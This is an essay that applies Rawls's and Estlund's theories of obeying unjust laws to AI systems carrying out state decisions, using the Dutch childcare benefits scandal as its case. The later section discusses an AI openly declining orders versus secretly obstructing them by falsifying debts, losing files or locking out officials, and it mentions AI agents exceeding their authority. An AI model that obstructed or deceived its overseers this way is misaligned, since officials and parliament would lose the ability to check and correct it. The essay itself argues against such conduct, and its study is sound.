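AI companies already publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. According to Kolt and colleagues, the Model Spec requires models to comply with applicable laws and ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Anthropic's original 2023 constitution drew some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service. Its values could conflict, and it gave little guidance on how to resolve the conflicts. The 2026 revision no longer incorporates those outside texts and is meant to give more guidance on conflicts.

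The two companies therefore seem to have started with different approaches. A requirement to comply with applicable law resembles law-following AI. Principles taken from a declaration of human rights are closer to the third approach, since a government can violate human rights while obeying its own laws. But Anthropic no longer uses the Declaration as a direct source, so this contrast fits the 2023 text better than the current one.

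Neither a legal compliance rule nor a chain of command settles by itself what the tax office's system should do. The compliance rule forbids the system to break the law, but collecting the food tax is legal. A chain of command determines whose instructions prevail when they conflict, but not whether the person at the top has the authority to give them. A general who had just seized the treasury could rank himself first, and the system would need a further principle about legitimate authority or grave injustice to refuse him.

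Kolt and colleagues also criticize companies for writing these documents with too little public input and for often leaving broad principles vague. For example, they say that guidance on a principle like "uphold fairness" amounts to a few short scenarios. Those scenarios would give little help to a model that had to decide whether the food tax was fair.

### What experiments have tested

A model can break the law even if a document requires it to obey. Kolt and colleagues call the evaluation of legal alignment a nascent field. Several existing benchmarks cover narrow areas, such as the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act. Other research has found that some AI systems trade on inside information, which would be illegal for a human trader.

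The proceedings also report that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored almost twenty percentage points higher than the older GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning. In 2022, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams, and by the spring of 2025 OpenAI's o3 was earning several A+ grades. Another study compared how models and human jurors judge whether someone was negligent for not taking a precaution. Both gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, although most legal scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more.

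These results suggest that a model could work out what the food tax requires and perhaps predict how ordinary people would judge a taxpayer's conduct. They don't show whether the model would carry out the tax. Neither Kolt and colleagues nor the workshop proceedings report an experiment on how models treat valid but unjust laws.

Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give a model the role of a tax official and ask it to draft the same seizure order under several versions of the law. In one version the tax would fall evenly on everyone, in another only on a minority without the vote, and in a third the law would enslave people who couldn't pay. They could then ask the same model to help a taxpayer avoid each tax, to see whether it treats carrying out an unjust law differently from helping someone escape one. The scoring would need some care, because if it measured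 only legal compliance, a model would lose points for refusing to carry out the slavery law.

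## Whether Rawls's conditions work for an AI that carries out collective decisions

Rawls's conditions describe how much injustice citizens should be willing to put up with from each other. An AI that carries out their decisions suffers no injustice, so it has none to put up with. Philosophers seem to have written little about how the conditions would apply to such an AI, so one has to infer most of the answer from what Rawls says about citizens and what others have written about people who carry out orders.

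### Sharing the burdens

Rawls's citizens comply to "share equitably in the inevitable imperfections of a constitutional system" (p. 312). A shopper who pays the unjust food tax takes her turn bearing the majority's mistakes and can expect others to take theirs. The tax office's AI system doesn't buy food or vote, so if the reason for complying is to share burdens fairly, that reason doesn't apply to it.

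Rawls's limits can restrain a machine only if they concern the hardship a law imposes on households. Someone might argue that compliance is easier to justify for a machine, because no law can weigh too heavily on it. But a machine that considered only its own hardship would carry out any order.

Perhaps the system's reason to collect comes from the officials it works for. The head of the tax office has the natural duty of justice, and by accepting her post she has also taken on an obligation to do the job. She may use software to send bailiffs if she may send them herself, but she may not have it process an order that she would have to refuse to sign. This seems right, but it gives the system no duty of its own. It also depends on her seeing what she is ordering. When an office sends out ten thousand demands overnight, one that a conscientious official would have refused to sign may go out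 without anyone looking at it.

The duties of the people who pay the food tax offer a more promising basis for collecting it. *Fighting Unjust Wars* (Renzo 2025) describes an argument about a prison guard and a man wrongly convicted by a fair court. According to the argument, the man has to accept his imprisonment because he owes support to his country's legitimate institutions even when they make mistakes, and the court's ruling also gives the guard a duty to detain him. Renzo is not writing about AI, but the argument extends naturally to the food tax. If a household has a duty to pay, that helps to justify collecting the money, even if the collector doesn't share the burden.

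This justification holds only where the household has a duty to comply. The collector can't rely on it if the tax would ruin the household, or if the household belongs to a permanent minority whose duty to comply is doubtful. It also fails when the people affected live under a different government. Renzo imagines a state that requires its citizens to dispose of toxic waste in a way that harms people in another state, who have no duty to accept the harm caused by the first state's mistakes. An AI system that managed the waste would need a justification that Rawls's argument about majority rule can't provide.

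A household's duty to pay a tax makes it permissible to collect the tax, but it doesn't follow that anyone has to collect it. An argument for that further duty could start from Rawls's constitutional convention. The delegates want laws to take effect, so they would presumably want the state to use systems that carry out laws dependably, as long as the injustice stays within the limits. The resulting duty would fall on the people who design and deploy the system. Rawls's theory probably can't support more than this for a machine that is not a person, but this may be enough in practice, since those people largely decide how the system behaves.

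### Carrying out an honest mistake

Rawls gives little guidance to people who inflict ordinary injustices on others. The American philosopher David Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), offers an argument that might fill this gap. He imagines a jailer, Jason, who has watched a trial on television and can see that the jury has convicted an innocent man. The rules were fair and the jurors acted in good faith, but they ignored evidence that cleared him. Jason could let the man escape without anyone knowing he did it on purpose. Estlund thinks Jason may carry out the twenty-year sentence, and indeed must.

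For readers who doubt this, Estlund changes the case so that the prisoner really did embezzle 1,000 dollars. Any sentence over five years is indefensible, but the court has given him twenty. It seems clear to Estlund that Jason may keep him locked up after the fifth year.

Jason can say that somebody else has properly considered the question of guilt. He couldn't say this if citizens sent people to prison by voting for whomever they wanted to be rid of, even if everyone had one vote. Estlund therefore proposes an "honest mistake standard", under which a mistaken order can bind the person who carries it out if it comes from a legitimate procedure that is designed to get the right answer and tends to succeed. But authority has only a limited "range of error". Jason need not inflict a punishment that is not even close to just for the crime, however good the procedure was.

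Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of war, rejects this kind of view. Estlund quotes him as saying that it would certainly be impermissible to execute a person one knows to be innocent, even if one's role requires it. McMahan (2007) also holds that most combatants who fight in unjust wars act impermissibly, although most have excuses that reduce their blame. Excuses such as a conscript's fear of prison don't transfer well to machines, so a tax office couldn't use them to defend what its software did. If McMahan is right, the people who deployed the software would have to answer for what it did. Estlund's position is easier to accept for taxes and fines than for executions, because the state can repay money it took by mistake.

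Estlund's argument doesn't require the jailer to share the prisoner's burden, so in that respect it fits an AI that carries out decisions better than Rawls's does. But Estlund is stricter about where the order comes from. Rawls expects citizens to put up with laws that result from "partial and self-interested views" (p. 311), while Estlund's argument about the jailer relies on the court having made an honest mistake. Suppose the landowners in the legislature passed the food tax without caring whether it was just. Their vote is more like the vote to be rid of people than like the trial. On Rawls's argument the shopper may have to pay the tax, but on Estlund's the tax office may lack the authority to make its staff or software collect it. Estlund allows that real politics always contains some bias and deception, so a generally conscientious legislature might keep its authority despite an occasional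 lapse like this.

A later paper, *The Weight of Authority in War* (Estlund, 2025), lists conditions that favour obedience. One is that the authority has already taken account of any relevant evidence available to the person it commands. Estlund suggests that a matter can permit disobedience only if the procedure did not consider it and the authority would have had no excuse for its decision had it done so. This gives a fairly usable rule for an AI that carries out collective decisions. The system should not reopen the legislature's debate over whether to tax food, but it could consider something the legislature did not, such as a file showing that a clerical error has doubled a particular family's bill.

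Renzo thinks the presumption in favour of obeying a mistaken order gives way when the recipient is justified in believing that it is mistaken and is sufficiently confident of this. He also asks for more scrutiny where error is more likely or the possible injustice is worse. If the recipient is a machine, the confidence it reports means little unless somebody has checked how often it is right.

It's also unclear which human role to compare the system with. In a comment that Estlund quotes, the philosopher David Luban describes the view of Gustav Radbruch, a German legal scholar who wrote just after the Second World War. Radbruch thought judges should not apply a statute whose injustice had become unbearable, but he exonerated executioners who carried out unjust sentences. An AI system that works out whether a family has committed fraud does something close to a judge's job, while one that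 only prints the demand is closer to the executioner. The tax office's system might do both.

### Who gives the orders

Many AIs that carry out collective decisions will work for bodies that have no constitution. Suppose the owners of a block of flats vote sixty to forty to have their management software fine tenants who hang washing on their balconies. The owners used majority rule, but the tenants had no vote. Rawls's case for accepting a majority's mistakes depends on a just constitution, which an owners' association doesn't have. If the tenants have to pay, it's because their leases require it and a nearly just state enforces leases. The software may then have a reason to respect the owners' legal rights, but it has no further reason to defer to their vote.

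Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, discuss who is entitled to make decisions about people through automated systems. They accept that companies often use powers that a legitimate state has already granted, such as the power to hire and fire under its employment laws. But automation often brings in outside suppliers, who make substantive policy choices that nobody has authorised them to make. Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to help decide whether to detain people before trial. Using it gave its supplier, Northpointe, some of the state's influence over detention.

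An AI that carries out a legislature's order may therefore also be carrying out a supplier's policy. Suppose parliament sets the rate of the food tax, but a supplier decides how high a household's risk score must be before the system sends bailiffs instead of a reminder. Rawls's argument gives people a reason to put up with the tax rate, but not with a badly chosen cutoff.

Developers don't generally train AI systems to make these distinctions. Kolt and colleagues say that most current techniques train systems to comply with policies written by companies or to satisfy individual users' preferences. A system trained this way might obey the tax office and the owners' association for much the same reason, although only the tax office is carrying out a law.

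A system could check facts such as whether parliament passed the statute and whether the tax office acted within its powers. It couldn't check in the same way whether the country is nearly just, because philosophers and citizens disagree about that. Developers could decide in advance which governments their systems will collect taxes for, but then companies would be deciding which countries deserve obedience.

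### One file and ten thousand files

Unjust orders are usually easiest to recognise when they deny a basic liberty. If a minister tells a system to remove everyone of a certain religion from the electoral register, the system can identify the injustice from the order alone. Neutral wording can conceal such a denial, as it did in Mississippi's reading test for voters, and the system would then have to examine the rule's results as well as its wording.

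The system may have the facts about hardship but no standard for judging them. It could calculate that a demand for £4,000 would take two months' income from one household and a year's from another. But Rawls leaves the threshold open, so somebody has to choose it. The legislature has the best claim to do so, and could write a hardship clause into the statute. If it hasn't, the system could still show an official what a demand would do to a household before anyone seized anything.

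No single order shows whether injustice is spread evenly over time, as Rawls requires. If a clerk asks a chatbot to draft one demand for repayment, the chatbot doesn't learn how the state has treated the family's neighbours for the past thirty years, whereas a system with the whole archive could check. Suppose a region has 100,000 households, 10,000 of them minority, and in one year the tax office sends out 400 demands, 200 of them to minority households. That is 2 per cent of minority households and about 0.22 per cent of the rest, so minority households are nine times as likely to receive one. If 400 clerks each handle one demand, none of them will notice the disparity, but a system that handles all 400 could calculate it at once.

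The difference wouldn't prove that the demands were unjust, since the minority might be nine times as likely to have claimed the benefit. But it would give someone a reason to investigate, perhaps years before the people affected could notice the pattern themselves.

To make this comparison, the system needs records of who belongs to the minority. Many people would reasonably object to a tax office that recorded their religion or ancestry, because it could use the records to single them out. Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. Human officials can sometimes do without such records. A clerk who has lived in the town all her life may know who always fares worst, though she may also belong to the group that benefits.

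### One model in place of thousands of officials

Replacing many officials with one AI system also changes the effect of refusing to carry out a decision. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that AI lets fewer people have a bigger effect on more choices in the lives of more people. One of his examples is Northpointe's COMPAS. In the past, an individual could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through the proper legislative and judicial processes, but Northpointe's chief executive could do so by telling the company's engineers to prefer one understanding of fairness to another.

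Lazar writes about how such systems exercise power, but his point also applies to refusals. Suppose 1,000 officials each receive an order to seize one family's goods, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. About 50 families will keep their goods, at least for a while. The chance that every official obeys is $0.95^{1000}$, which is practically zero.

Now suppose copies of a single model do all of this work, and the model also has a 5 per cent chance of judging the orders too unjust to carry out. On average it refuses 50 orders, just as the officials do. But every copy makes the same judgment, so there is a 95 per cent chance that all 1,000 families lose their goods and a 5 per cent chance that none do.

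Rawls's delegates would have reason to dislike both a model that can refuse to carry out laws and one that always obeys. They want laws to take effect, so they would not want to give a veto to a model that nobody elected, or to the company that trained it. But if the model always obeys, they lose the scattered refusals by human officials that soften a bad law and show legislators that something is wrong with it. Those refusals are an imperfect safeguard, since whether a family is spared may depend on who opens its file. Officials can also refuse for bad reasons, as southern officials did when they ignored the Supreme Court's ruling on bus segregation.

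The effect of scale is especially clear when someone resigns rather than carry out an order. Estlund accepts that a jailer may resign with due notice, but doubts that a jailer may resign on the spot to avoid carrying out an unjust sentence. If one jailer may do this, so may each replacement, and then nobody has to carry out the sentence. In a real prison, somebody would probably agree to do it. If every jailer were a copy of the same model, though, they would all refuse if one did. A tax office that relies on a single model therefore needs to keep some people who can do the work.

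### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2012, the Dutch tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). It stopped their childcare allowance without giving reasons and demanded back what it had already paid. Some families fell into serious financial trouble, couples divorced, and the authorities took some children out of their parents' custody. The case is useful for asking when Rawls's conditions would have failed and what an AI carrying out the policy could have known. It doesn't show how such an AI would behave, because people and courts carried out most of these actions, with some help from risk profiles.

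The trouble began with the statute. Van Nispen (2024), a member of parliament who chaired the second of two parliamentary inquiries, explains that parents had to estimate their own income to receive an advance, which exposed them to large financial risks. The law had no hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules. The legislature also left the meaning of Article 26 unclear, which contributed to an "all or nothing" approach in which a small shortcoming could cost a family its whole allowance. Suppose a mother received €9,000 for a year's childcare but couldn't prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share. She could owe the full €9,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have required her to repay only a small part of it.

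The first inquiry's report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), describes two other practices. Under the "80/20" approach, the tax authority acted against whole groups and risked pursuing law-abiding parents who had no means of redress. The name apparently refers to the shares of guilty and innocent people that officials expected to find. The authority also did not let parents it accused of malice or gross negligence pay in instalments. The report blames the legislature, the administration and the courts, which dismissed general principles of good governance until October 2019.

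It is harder to say exactly who suffered. NL Times reported that dual nationality brought parents under suspicion. The House's report confirms that the fraud policy used risk profiles that included nationality, but the profiles were outside the inquiry's remit, so it left them to the Dutch Data Protection Agency.

The number of victims is also in dispute. The government at first expected several thousand but eventually compensated 44,000 people, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of these people were not really victims. The finance ministry says nobody can draw a well-founded conclusion about the number without reassessing every file.

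The table applies Rawls's conditions and Estlund's standard to these facts. Neither inquiry uses these tests, so the dates are only estimates.

| Condition | When it would have failed | What an executing AI could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Near justice | Probably never, for the country as a whole | That a democratic parliament had passed the law and the courts upheld the demands |
| Hardship in a particular case | With the first ruinous demand over a small error, perhaps in 2012 | The size of the error, the demand and the family's estimated income |
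| Basic liberties | Arguably, when officials took money from people as fraudsters without giving reasons | That the file contained no stated reasons and no reply from the parent |
| Even spread over groups | Gradually, if demands fell mainly on parents with a second nationality | The pattern, if it could compare all the files |
| Estlund's honest mistake standard | At the start of the 80/20 approach, and for all or nothing some time after August 2013 | The group instructions and internal warnings, if someone gave it access |

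Hardship would have been the earliest and clearest warning. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* quotes the chair of the second inquiry, who later described letters telling people to repay €125,000 in a short time. The allowance depended on income, so the authority would normally have had an estimate of what a family earned. A system could have recognised, without a detailed theory of hardship, that a family on €25,000 a year could not meet a demand for five years' income over a missing receipt.

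The argument that the state denied basic liberties is weaker, because the parents kept their votes and could speak freely. But Rawls's list of basic liberties includes freedom from arbitrary arrest and seizure "as defined by the concept of the rule of law" (§11, p. 53). The authority arguably breached this freedom when it took back money from people it had labelled fraudsters without telling them why.

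Estlund's standard gives different results for different parts of the policy. The all-or-nothing approach might have started as an honest misreading of an unclear article. In August 2013, however, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs warned that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. Ministers heard this and carried on, which made it harder to call the policy an honest mistake. The 80/20 approach could hardly have met the standard at any point, because the tax authority accepted in advance that it would pursue some innocent people, while a fair trial makes a serious effort to avoid convicting them.

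A system that followed the law as the courts interpreted it would have kept sending these demands until October 2019. The inquiry says that the courts helped to prolong a practice that was harsher than the law required, so a system that interpreted Article 26 for itself might have done better. But few people would want a tax office's software to overrule the courts. It would be safer for the system to report that the article allowed a milder reading and that the harsher one was ruining people.

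Even a careful system would have depended on the information the authority gave it. Officials at one ministry gave the warning in 2013, but the tax authority belonged to another, and the inquiry found that ministries shared information poorly. If staff had entered "fraud" in a parent's file, the system might have had no contrary evidence, because nobody had given the parent a chance to reply.

The compensation scheme had a similar problem, if NRC's sources are right. The government counted parents as victims if the authority had stopped their allowance without first sending them a letter, since they then had no chance to defend themselves. The sources say the responsible ministers knew about records of these letters but blocked officials from using them. If 20,000 payments of at least €30,000 each were mistaken, they would total at least €600 million. An AI system could have found the discrepancy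 quickly if it had the records, but would otherwise have paid in good faith. None of Rawls's limits would have justified refusing to pay, because the cost to each taxpayer was small, but the system could have reported the letters while making the payments.

### Declining and obstructing

A system that receives an unjust order can openly decline it, which falls between carrying it out and preventing it. To decline, the system leaves the order undone, explains why and passes the file to a human official. If it instead enters a false debt, loses the file or locks officials out so that they can't send the demand, it obstructs the order.

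Rawls's concern for majority rule and mutual trust is a strong reason against obstruction. If software secretly altered debts, parliament couldn't tell whether its laws worked, and taxpayers would have no reason to trust their bills. Openly declining an order does much less damage to majority rule and trust, because the order remains valid and someone else can carry it out. Estlund similarly distinguishes a jailer who resigns, leaving the court's decision in place, from one who thwarts it by letting the prisoner escape.

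An AI's refusal to carry out a decision differs from obstruction only if somebody else can do the work. If the tax office has dismissed all its clerks, even a polite and fully explained refusal stops the tax as effectively as sabotage would. The office could avoid this by keeping enough trained staff to handle the cases the AI declines.

Slavery is the hardest case for a rule against obstruction. Rawls rules out complying with an order to enslave someone, but that doesn't settle whether one may secretly sabotage the order. Few people would blame someone who lied to protect a fugitive slave, and holding an AI to a stricter standard may seem strange.

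Designers have to choose how a system will behave before they know what orders it will receive. If they build it to deceive officials whenever it is convinced that an order is gravely unjust, it will also deceive them when it is wrong. Reports in 2026 of AI agents exceeding their authority also count against giving such systems wide discretion. Rawls's protesters show their sincerity by accepting punishment, which a system with nothing to lose can't do. At most, it can offer a clear record of what it declined to do and why, so that people can check its reasons.

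Suppose that in 2013 the Dutch authority had used a system that declined to demand back a whole year's allowance over a small error, and instead sent each case to an official with a calculation of how the demand would affect the family. The officials might have approved every demand, since their real counterparts sent such demands for years. But someone would have had to sign each one, and the authority could have counted them. According to the House's report, parliament repeatedly received incomplete, inaccurate or late information about the allowance. With a monthly count of declined cases, parliament could have learned of the problem about four years before the National Ombudsman's 2017 report on several hundred families.
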